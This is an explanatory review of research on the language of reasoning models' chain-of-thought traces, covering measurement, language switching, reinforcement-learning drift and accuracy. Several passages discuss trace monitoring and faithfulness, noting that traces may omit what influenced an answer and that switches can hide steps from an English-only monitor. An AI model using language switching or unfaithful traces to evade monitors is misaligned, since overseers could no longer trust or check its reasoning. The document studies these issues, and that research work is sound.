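# How the language of a model's reasoning trace affects its safety and faithfulness

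## What a reasoning trace is and how its language is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the format common in 2024 and 2025. People now ask these models questions in many languages, but the trace is not always in the language of the question. The language of the trace can affect how well the model reasons, whether it refuses a harmful request, and how much a reader can learn from the trace.

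The model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides this output into a thinking phase, which is the reasoning trace, and an answering phase. A marker after the user's prompt opens the trace, in which the model breaks the problem down, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. A second marker closes the trace, and the answer follows. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the answer can draw on the trace as well as the prompt, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will draw on the trace.

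Much of the interest in traces comes from oversight, because a trace is ordinary text, while a model's internal computations are hard to interpret. According to *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026), traces are useful to safety monitors because they offer a view of the process behind an answer. A monitor is a person or program that reads traces to detect unsafe or dishonest behaviour, ideally before it shows in the answer. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can check a trace only if they can read its language. Safety researchers also score the answers, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

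### Prompt language, trace language and answer language

Suppose a user asks in Swahili how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that any such number must be a multiple of 60 and that only 60 is in range. It then replies in Swahili that there is one. The prompt and answer languages are Swahili, and the trace language is English. Tam and colleagues found that the models they tested reasoned in English about Swahili and Telugu questions but answered in the language of the question.

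The language can also change partway through a trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the same arithmetic question, this time asked in English. The trace begins in English, switches to Chinese to list the multiples of 60, and returns to English for the conclusion. Language switching, in this sense, is an unrequested change of language within one trace.

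Trace language and answer language need separate scores because a model can reason in one language and answer in another. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in the language of the question, then identified the language of each part. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model, wrote none of its traces in Arabic for Arabic mathematics problems at any of four difficulty levels. Yet at least 90% of its answers were in Arabic even at the hardest level, so the answers alone would wrongly suggest that it reasons in Arabic. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, largely stopped using Bengali in both traces and answers when the problems got harder. Between the easiest Bengali problems and the next level up, the share of traces in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6% and the share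 of answers from 98.1% to 0.5%.

Translating a prompt may also change the language of the reasoning trace. If a model refuses less often after a harmful request is translated from English into Swahili, the cause could be the new prompt language or a change in the trace language.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

High-resource languages have a lot of text available for training models, and low-resource languages have little. Developers rarely publish what they trained on, so researchers use public collections of web text as a stand-in. A common choice is *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which merges two large web collections and removes noisy and duplicate documents. It holds 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. English accounts for 2,847 billion of them, or 45%. Chinese has 227 billion, Japanese 108 billion, Thai 16 billion and Bengali 9.6 billion. Resck and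 colleagues give counts for Swahili and Yoruba as powers of ten, equal to about 31 million and 43,000 tokens. English therefore has roughly 90,000 times as much text as Swahili.

The Yoruba figure amounts to less text than a typical novel, but models can write some usable Yoruba, so they have presumably seen more of it elsewhere. Resck and colleagues call the counts only a proxy for training data, since developers may add curated, translated or synthetic text.

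The line between high- and low-resource languages is a convention, so a finding about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without a list of the languages included. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) classes a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, the web archive from which CulturaX also derives, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and classes Bengali as medium-resource. But when it lists the languages of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, it classes Bengali as low-resource alongside Swahili, although CulturaX has about 300 times as much Bengali as Swahili. Both papers class Arabic as medium-resource, but it would be high-resource by its share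 of CulturaX, which is 1.1%.

### Measuring the language of a trace

The most important measure here is the language compliance rate, the proportion of a trace that is in the target language, from 0 to 1. To calculate it, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the text between the two markers into sentences and identify each sentence's language with GlotLID, a program designed with low-resource languages in mind.

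Other researchers use other units. Qi and colleagues assign one language to the whole trace and report the percentage of traces that match the request. Wang and colleagues identify the language of each line and compute the entropy of the mix, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of language i. These measures can disagree about the same text. Take a trace of ten equally long sentences, each on its own line, with six in English and four in Swahili, when the target was Swahili:

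- The compliance rate is 0.4.
- A whole-trace label would be English, so the trace counts as a complete failure. With seven Swahili sentences it would count as a complete success.
- The entropy is 0.67, using natural logarithms. Entropy measures mixing only, so a trace entirely in the wrong language scores 0, exactly like one entirely in the right language.

The whole-trace label is the crudest of these. *AdaMame* (2026) reports that it can give a perfect score of 1.0 to a trace with substantial switching. The paper instead proposes the harmonic mean of two pass rates, one for lines and one for words, so a low value on either lowers the score. Counting words also catches small switches, and *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) notes that a switch can be as short as a single word. That paper's measures include the Code-mixing Index, which is based on the dominant language's share of the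 words and rises as switching increases.

All of these methods need text that a classifier can recognise, but traces contain a lot of text that isn't in any language, such as equations, or that is otherwise hard to classify. Wang and colleagues label a line "unknown" when the classifier's confidence is below 0.5, and find that such lines usually mix languages or consist mostly of symbols. Including or excluding these lines can change a result substantially. If 30 lines out of 100 are equations and the other 70 are in Swahili, the compliance rate is 0.7 with the equations in the total and 1.0 without them.

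Quotations cause a different error. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes an English trace for a Japanese word problem about the rolls of fibre needed to make a robe. The model quotes Japanese phrases from the question and works out in English what each one means. A human reader would call the reasoning English. A classifier must assign one label to sentences that are half Japanese, and a word count would show heavy language switching even though all the Japanese is quoted from the question.

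The language of short fragments is even harder to identify. Zhao and colleagues computed compliance for the same traces by sentence and by token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on English questions, the rate was 0.96 by sentence and 0.45 by token. For French traces that the researchers had started in French, it was 0.97 by sentence and 0.17 by token. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of identifying a language from one token, and to borrowed and quoted words. The sentence seems the most sensible of the available units, but comparisons between studies often involve a rate per sentence and a rate per trace, which are different quantities.

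### Setting the trace language at run time

Developers can train a model to reason in a chosen language, for example with a language consistency reward, which the model receives for keeping its trace in that language. Other methods work at run time, without changing the model.

The simplest way to control the language of a reasoning trace is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues write this instruction in the target language, for example the German for "Please always think in German."

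Prefilling means writing the first words of the trace for the model in a chosen language, so that it continues in that language. Zhao and colleagues inserted the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German" directly after the marker that opens the trace. Because each token depends on the text before it, an opening in German makes further German more likely. The prefix need not mention language. Tam and colleagues collected traces in each language and used the most common opening words as the prefix, with "Okay" for English, "Primero" for Spanish and "Kwa" for Swahili.

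A more forceful method limits which scripts the model may write. At every step, the model scores each token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen based on those scores. Wang and colleagues blocked every token from a disallowed script for the length of the trace, then let the model write its answer freely. They filtered by script because languages share tokens. English and French use many of the same strings of Latin letters, while Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, keeps scripts apart. A Latin-only rule can therefore exclude Arabic letters but cannot choose between English and French. It also doesn't stop foreign-language text transliterated into the permitted script, a limit that *CHERRY* (2026) notes for its own version of the method. When *CHERRY* applied a Latin-only rule to a Korean prompt, the count of Korean characters fell from 46 to 9. The remaining 9 came from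 tokens that encode fragments of characters, which the rule exempts.

Instructions often fail. Zhao and colleagues compared them with prefilling on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. These are some of their sentence-level compliance rates:

| Model | Target language | Test | Instruction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | French | MMMLU | 0.05 | 0.97 |
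| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Bengali | MMMLU | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Swahili | MMMLU | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | French | MGSM | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | German | MGSM | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The evidence strongly favors prefilling on MMMLU but is less clear on MGSM. When instructed to reason in French, the 32B model wrote almost no French on MMMLU but used French almost exclusively on MGSM. On MGSM, prefilling lowered the model's compliance with the requested language, by half in German.

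Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast between the tests. Qi and colleagues gave the same 32B model instructions in 11 languages. Its traces matched the requested language 94.0% of the time on MGSM but only 46.3% of the time on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Prefilling raised the AIME figure to 97.9%. The match was especially low for French. When both the AIME question and the instruction called for French, about 97% of the traces were in English, and the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same problem. Shafique and Marchisio found an effect of difficulty within a single benchmark. In Telugu, the share of the 7B model's traces in the requested language fell from 99.2% on the easiest problems to 11.7% at the next level.

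The drop in German is harder to explain, because Qi and colleagues found that prefilling *raised* the match on MGSM with the same model and a nearly identical prefix, from 94.0% to 98.8% averaged over the 11 languages. The different units of measurement may account for some of the discrepancy, since a trace with barely half its sentences in German can still get German as its single label, but this is a guess.

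Blocking tokens does not seem to have much advantage over prefilling. Tam and colleagues compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found no significant difference in performance. They chose prefilling because it works better with tokens that several languages share. Some researchers now combine methods. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, puts an instruction in the prompt and a prefix at the start of the trace. Forcing a model to reason in a language other than English often lowers its accuracy.

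Most of these rates come from open-weight models of 2025, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Shafique and Marchisio found that instructions also failed in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a later open model whose traces for Chinese problems were mostly not in Chinese at every difficulty level.

### Faithfulness

A readable trace helps a monitor only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects that process, and the term covers two properties. Reliance is how much the answer changes when the trace is changed. Researchers test it by cutting a trace short, replacing it with filler or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Disclosure is whether the trace states what the model internally represents or what influenced its answer. One test is to plant a hint in the prompt,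 confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Resck and colleagues, who measure reliance, point out that a trace can influence an answer and still omit something else that influenced it. A trace might conceivably also mention the hint but play no part in producing the answer. Either property could vary with the trace language, and evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

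## Which language models reason in and why they switch

A reasoning model has a default language for its reasoning trace, which it uses unless asked to use another. In the open-weight models that researchers have studied, the default is usually English and sometimes Chinese, even when the prompt is in neither language.

### Default trace languages

Tam and colleagues asked four open-weight models questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Telugu and Swahili. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, are distilled models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs. The other two, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, come from Alibaba's Qwen team. All four reasoned mainly in English or Chinese, which the paper calls "reasoning hubs". QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B used English so consistently that the trace and answer were in different languages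 in over 90% of cases, presumably not counting English prompts. The distilled 14B model sometimes reasoned in the prompt language.

The prompt language had some effect on which hub language the models used. Swahili and Telugu prompts led to English traces, but for Japanese and Korean prompts the models reasoned either in the prompt language or in Chinese, which Tam and colleagues attribute to similarity between the languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* casts doubt on that explanation. Its corpus contains 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. Where traces mixed languages, the dominant language tended to be Chinese for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts and English for most others. Arabic and Hindi are not close to Chinese in vocabulary, grammar or script, so similarity cannot explain this pattern. A few models that favour Chinese could account for it, since the corpus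 pools models with very different training.

Very little training can set a model's default language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with s1, the same models after further training on 1,000 English reasoning samples from R1. The original models replied to Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese mathematics questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt included eight worked examples in English. The s1 models replied mostly in English.

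For each of those four languages, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were entirely in English. Most of the rest followed a pattern the paper calls quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question in the original language and then works out its meaning in English. In the Japanese problem about the robe, s1 quotes the phrase for using half as much white fibre, explains it in English, and works out that the Japanese word for "that" refers to the two rolls of blue fibre, so the robe needs one white roll and three rolls in all. It then compares the phrase with a Japanese wording of its own that would have changed the problem.

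The paper takes this last step as a sign that s1 reasons about the Japanese itself and does not merely translate it first. One example can't establish that, but it shows that an English trace may depend heavily on the model's understanding of another language. The paper traces s1's habit of quoting phrases and then interpreting them to its English training samples, which do the same. In at least 70% of the cases where s1 mixed languages within a sentence, it took the foreign words from the question without putting them in quotation marks. Russian was a partial exception, because s1 more often wrote whole sentences in Russian before returning to English.

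### Early reports of switching

Quoting the question is an orderly kind of mixing. The switches that first drew attention were harder to explain.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but did not constrain what the reasoning said. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the traces were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the underlying model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. For R1, it added a language consistency reward, which slightly lowered performance. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the developers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 also use such rewards to suppress switching.

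Similar reports about OpenAI's o1 appeared in early January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek released R1. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* described users who saw Chinese characters appear, apparently at random, while the model worked. TechSpot quoted a 9 January post by the AI researcher Ted Xiao, who wrote that the newest models often switched to Chinese in the middle of hard problems. Xiao suggested the outside firms that label PhD-level reasoning data for AI companies as a possible cause. These reports are anecdotal, and because OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, outsiders could not count how often the model switched or check what it was doing at the time.

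In the example from Wang and colleagues, the model counts the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. It starts in English, noting that such a number is a common multiple of the three and working out that the least common multiple is 60. With only the multiples of 60 up to 100 left to count, it switches to Chinese, restates the remaining task, proposes listing the candidates, and rejects 60 × 2 = 120 because it is over 100. It then returns to English, confirms that only 60 qualifies, and gives the answer as 1.

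The model switches languages between two steps, and the argument continues uninterrupted. The Chinese passage contains nothing that couldn't have been written in English. A monitor that processes only English would have access to the conclusion but not to the check that supports it.

The example is not typical, however. Wang and colleagues call it illustrative, and they found that English prompts seldom lead to switching. They measured the mixing entropy of R1's traces on a set of logic puzzles, where 0 means a trace uses a single language. It was 0.02 for English prompts and 0.48 for French ones.

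### When switching happens

The logic puzzles are "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which characters are lying. Wang and colleagues varied the number of characters from two to eight, for seven levels of difficulty, and translated the puzzles into five languages. They also used 18 subjects from a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test.

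The models mostly stayed in the prompt language when it was English or Chinese and mixed languages more when it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. For Arabic puzzles, the distilled 70B model's traces contained Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, though some of the Persian may be a classifier error because Arabic and Persian share most of their script. The pattern is loose. The full R1 mixed languages very little for Arabic (entropy 0.06) and Japanese (0.01), and more for Hindi (0.22) and French (0.48). French was also the language in which R1 most often failed to follow an instruction about its trace language on the AIME competition problems. French has plenty of training text, so scarcity doesn't explain this.

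Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, switched languages far more often when prompted in Chinese than in English. On the MATH-500 problems, 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts contained at least one switch, compared with 0.6% of its responses to English prompts. The responses to Chinese prompts averaged 7.2 switches per problem, but only 4.3% of their tokens were in English, so most switches were short insertions.

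Li and colleagues sort the switches into four patterns:

- The most common is a change of word or phrase, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is one token, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous.
- The model uses English for technical terms, such as "polynomial long division".
- It uses stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", in otherwise Chinese text.
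- It changes language completely after getting stuck. This tends to happen on harder problems, and the model often fails to solve them even after the change.

Switching varies with difficulty in both studies. Wang and colleagues found that entropy mostly rose with the number of characters in the puzzle. In mathematics, the distilled 70B model's entropy was 0.11 on elementary questions, 0.32 on high-school questions and 0.39 on college questions. Harder problems also produce longer traces, which leave more room for switches. But Li and colleagues still found slightly more frequent switching in longer responses after dividing their counts by response length.

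Entropy was also higher in science, technology and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences, although the models' accuracy did not clearly show that the technical subjects were harder. Part of this gap could arise because symbols and isolated terms are hard to classify.

The most detailed results on difficulty are from 2026. Shafique and Marchisio used PolyMath, a benchmark with four levels that run from school mathematics to olympiad and frontier problems, in eight languages. As the problems got harder, they saw four patterns in the language of the output:

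- It can stay right throughout. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, kept to English on English problems at every level, even as its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%.
- It can be wrong throughout, as with the Arabic problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 never reasoned about in Arabic. The same model behaved similarly in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu.
- It can decline gradually. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 97.1% of its traces in Russian on the easiest Russian problems and 86.7% on the hardest.
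- It can collapse between one level and the next, which the paper defines as a drop of at least 30 percentage points. The 7B model's traces collapsed in five of the eight languages.

When the trace language collapsed, accuracy sometimes rose, even though the problems were harder. These are the 7B model's results on the easiest level and the one above it:

| Prompt language | Traces in that language | Accuracy |
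|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems because it switches to a language it reasons better in. This is plausible, especially for Swahili, in which the model could solve almost no problems when asked to reason in it. But each level contains different problems. School problems may depend more on understanding the wording, which would lower accuracy on Swahili problems whichever language the trace is in. A cleaner test would compare traces in two languages on the same problems.

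The models in this study were also told to reason in the prompt language, so a collapse is a failure to follow an instruction, which is not quite the same as spontaneous switching. The study also tested two models without that instruction, while still asking for answers in the prompt language, and both still gave some answers in the wrong language. At the hardest level, fewer than 90% of the 7B model's answers were in the right language for six of the eight languages, and the same was true of Phi-4-mini-reasoning for seven.

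None of the three non-reasoning models in the study showed a collapse in answer language. One of them, Phi-4-mini-instruct, is from the same model family as Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which did. This suggests that something in how developers train models to reason contributes to the collapse.

### Training data as an explanation

The simplest explanation for which language a model defaults to, and why it switches, is that models reason in the languages they have seen most. DeepSeek explains R1-Zero this way, and several other results fit. The s1 models moved to English after training on 1,000 English samples. Wang and colleagues compared three distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from and found that distillation raised average entropy in all three, from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.17 to 0.26, and 0.07 to 0.23. In the last pair, which began from Llama 3.3, entropy for Arabic puzzles rose from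 0.08 to 0.51. The 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for distillation were in English and Chinese, according to *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*. Training on them would therefore strengthen those languages at the expense of others.

Training data is a better explanation for which languages appear in a reasoning trace than for when they appear. A fixed mix of data doesn't explain why a model would reason in Telugu on easy problems but switch away from it on harder ones. Wang and colleagues did not trace switching to its origins in training, and the contents of most training sets are not public.

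### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can change the trace language even if the reward has no term for language. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, shows how. It samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each one against the rest of the group:

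A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem written in Ukrainian, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reasons in Ukrainian in twelve attempts and in English in four, and gets three right in each language. Subtracting the mean reward (6/16 = 0.375) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.484) gives each correct attempt a score of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The English attempts average +0.77 and the Ukrainian attempts −0.26. Training raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring attempts, so the next group will probably contain more English, and the process repeats.

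*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tests this directly. The experimenters translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages and trained three small models on it with GRPO, separately for each language. They then measured accuracy and the share of words in the training language, leaving out mathematical notation. Some of the results, before and after training:

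| Starting model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |

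The Llama model switched from Ukrainian to English between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, and its accuracy jumped over the same steps. OLMo-2, trained mainly on English, switched to English from all five languages. The other two models did not switch from Chinese or Japanese. The training data still matters because it determines whether English attempts have an advantage for the reward to amplify.

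Harder training problems made the drift away from Korean worse. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, the Qwen model still used Korean for 94.0% of its words. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on Korean MATH-500 problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The model also drifted on general-knowledge questions in Korean, where only 23.4% of its words were Korean.

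This is the best evidence on why traces drift into English, since the researchers controlled the starting model, the data and the reward. It doesn't explain why Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but kept most of its Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. The difference may be due to chance. If a model happens to succeed in English a few times early in training, the reward can make it use English more often, which produces more successes in English to reward. Without those early successes, the switch may never start. Llama also gained almost as much accuracy in Thai, where it mostly kept the language, as in Ukrainian, where it didn't, so scores can rise without a switch to English. The models are tiny by current standards, though the paper reports the same trade-off at larger sizes.

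Li and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by comparing released models that had been through different stages of training. They counted switches in responses to the Chinese MATH-500 problems:

| Model | Main training after pre-training | Responses with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
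| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers only | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with a language consistency reward | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on human examples and preferences suppresses switching, because people mostly write and prefer text in one language, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers brings it out. The Qwen rows fit this explanation well, but the DeepSeek rows fit it poorly. R1-Zero had the purest form of this reinforcement learning, yet it switched in fewer responses than R1, which had a reward against switching. This result also conflicts with DeepSeek's own account. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which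 always takes the most probable token, may be responsible. The conflict is smaller when switching is measured by tokens. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language, against 0.38% for R1, so it switched less often but for longer stretches.

Their third piece of evidence comes from checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during training. They took a 1.5B distilled model that other researchers had trained further with GRPO and ran its checkpoints on English problems. The share of responses with a switch rose from 25% at the start to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. At each checkpoint up to step 800, responses with a switch also scored higher than those without one, as they must for GRPO to favour them. At step 1,200 they scored lower, 0.555 against 0.611, although Li and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64,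 which suggests a small sample. This much switching is also odd, because two larger distilled models in the same paper never switched on English prompts. Li and colleagues call their claim about this stage of training preliminary, because the released models differ in more than one respect.

A language can also become more common for reasons unrelated to how well the model reasons in it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave one way when it reasoned in one language and another way when it reasoned in a second. They then applied reinforcement learning that neither rewarded nor constrained the trace language, and the balance between the languages still changed. Training can favour a language simply because it goes along with behaviour that earns reward, so more switching after reinforcement learning does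 not prove that switching helps.

### Internal representations

A model may switch languages because its internal processing already leans towards another language. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. They recorded the script of the top prediction at each layer. When the distilled 70B model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the intermediate layers, and Hindi's own script, Devanagari, appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the written trace.

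For Arabic and Hindi puzzles, the correlation between the scripts in the layers and in the traces was between 0.72 and 1.00 across three models. The paper concludes that switching reflects the models' internal preferences. The correlations support this less strongly than their size suggests, because each rests on at most seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate. Some agreement is also expected because the layers are predicting the text the model then writes. For example, a model in the middle of an English sentence will have English words in its later layers.

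The early layers are more informative, since Latin script was already prominent there on Hindi puzzles. This is consistent with the model having to convert its reasoning into Hindi at the end and sometimes not doing so. But a correlation cannot show that the internal preference causes the switch. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal state and see whether the trace language changes too. Even then, they would still need to explain how training produced the preference.

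### Usefulness

If switching helped models reach correct answers, training on correct answers would encourage it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of script by restricting which scripts models could use in the trace. On Hindi puzzles, forcing three distilled models to reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting models to the prompt's own script worked about as well as no restriction. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one of them. On these puzzles, the benefit seems to come from reasoning in a language the model handles well, with no added benefit from alternating between two such languages.

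*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* finds a similar pattern after adjusting for question difficulty, the language's resources and overall differences between models. Answers tended to be better when the switches used words with the right meaning, but worse when the switches read more fluently. In a larger set of over 80,000 traces, mostly English reasoning was associated with correct answers and dense switching with incorrect ones. These are correlations, and a model may switch more because it is already struggling with the question.

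Li and colleagues make the strongest case that switching itself is useful. On MATH-500 with Chinese prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of problems when free to switch languages. When they restricted it to Chinese by blocking every English token, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems (p = 0.0017).

The comparison shows that the restriction hurts performance, but it doesn't quite show that switching helps. Each time the model is about to write "undefined", the block forces it to choose a less probable token, and the trace continues from text that the model would not otherwise have produced. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such hard constraints may reduce performance by themselves. Blocking an equal number of Chinese words that have close Chinese synonyms would have given a useful baseline.

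The result also reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to switch. Li and colleagues think the model is stronger in Chinese on these questions, probably because it saw similar ones in Chinese during training, but switches to English anyway.

They then tried to predict which switches help. For many positions in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, they generated the rest of the response twice, once with a switch and once without. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced the others at points where both languages were probable. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the response with it was correct, harmful if only the response without it was correct, and neutral otherwise. Of the 2,670 labelled positions from Gaokao Cloze, 76% were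 neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful.

With these labels they trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts the label. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced those it classed as beneficial. Accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the problems. These are small gains on small test sets. Each Gaokao Cloze test split is a fifth of the dataset, about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one problem per split. On AIME, which has 30 problems, a probe trained on MATH-500 made no difference, and one trained on Gaokao Cloze raised accuracy by 3.33 points, or one problem.

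Li and colleagues conclude that switching is "a deliberate strategy that LLMs adopt to improve complex reasoning". If switching is deliberate, the model should at least switch when that is likely to help and not when it isn't. Their results give little support for this. Most switches made no difference to the answer, the model kept switching to English on exam questions where it did better in Chinese, and it often failed after changing language completely. The probe's limited success is also slight evidence against deliberateness. If the activations contain information about which switches will help, and an outside program can raise accuracy by using it, then the model was not making full use of that information.

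The evidence better supports the claim that being free to switch languages helped one model on average on MATH-500 with Chinese prompts. Reinforcement learning could produce this benefit without the model planning its switches, by strengthening whatever habits happened to accompany correct answers, including some that hurt performance on other problems. To show more than an average benefit, researchers would need to compare a model's own switches with switches forced at similar points in the same traces, and find that the model's own switches help more often.

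## How the trace language changes the quality of reasoning

On most tests, models give more correct answers when they reason in English than when they reason in the language of the question. On one set of mathematics problems, the difference averaged about two percentage points for Chinese and more than 30 for Swahili. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the language of the trace, because if the prompt language also changed, a drop in accuracy could come from the model misunderstanding the question.

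### Accuracy by trace language

Tam and colleagues translated the MATH-500 problems into seven languages and gave them to four models. For each problem, they prefilled the trace once in English and once in the language of the problem. The accuracies below are averages over the four models. The last column gives the smallest and largest advantage of English for any single model, in percentage points:

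| Prompt language | English trace | Trace in prompt language | Advantage of English, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | −1.4 to 5.2 |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | 0.2 to 19.0 |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 0.6 to 28.2 |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | −1.0 to 33.4 |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 2.8 to 42.0 |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | 18.6 to 31.8 |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 12.2 to 42.8 |

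Telugu and Swahili are the only languages in which every model lost more than ten points. In the others, the loss varied widely by model. Averaged over the seven languages, the loss was 26.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 16.1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 11.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5.4 for QwQ-32B. On Japanese problems, the 8B model solved 74.6% with English traces and 32.6% with Japanese ones, while QwQ-32B solved 90.2% and 87.4%.

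Tam and colleagues also ran the models without any prefix. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B reason in English by default, so an English prefix made almost no difference to them. On Swahili problems, QwQ-32B solved 68.2% without the prefix and 67.8% with it. For these two models, the gap is the accuracy they lose when made to reason in a language other than English.

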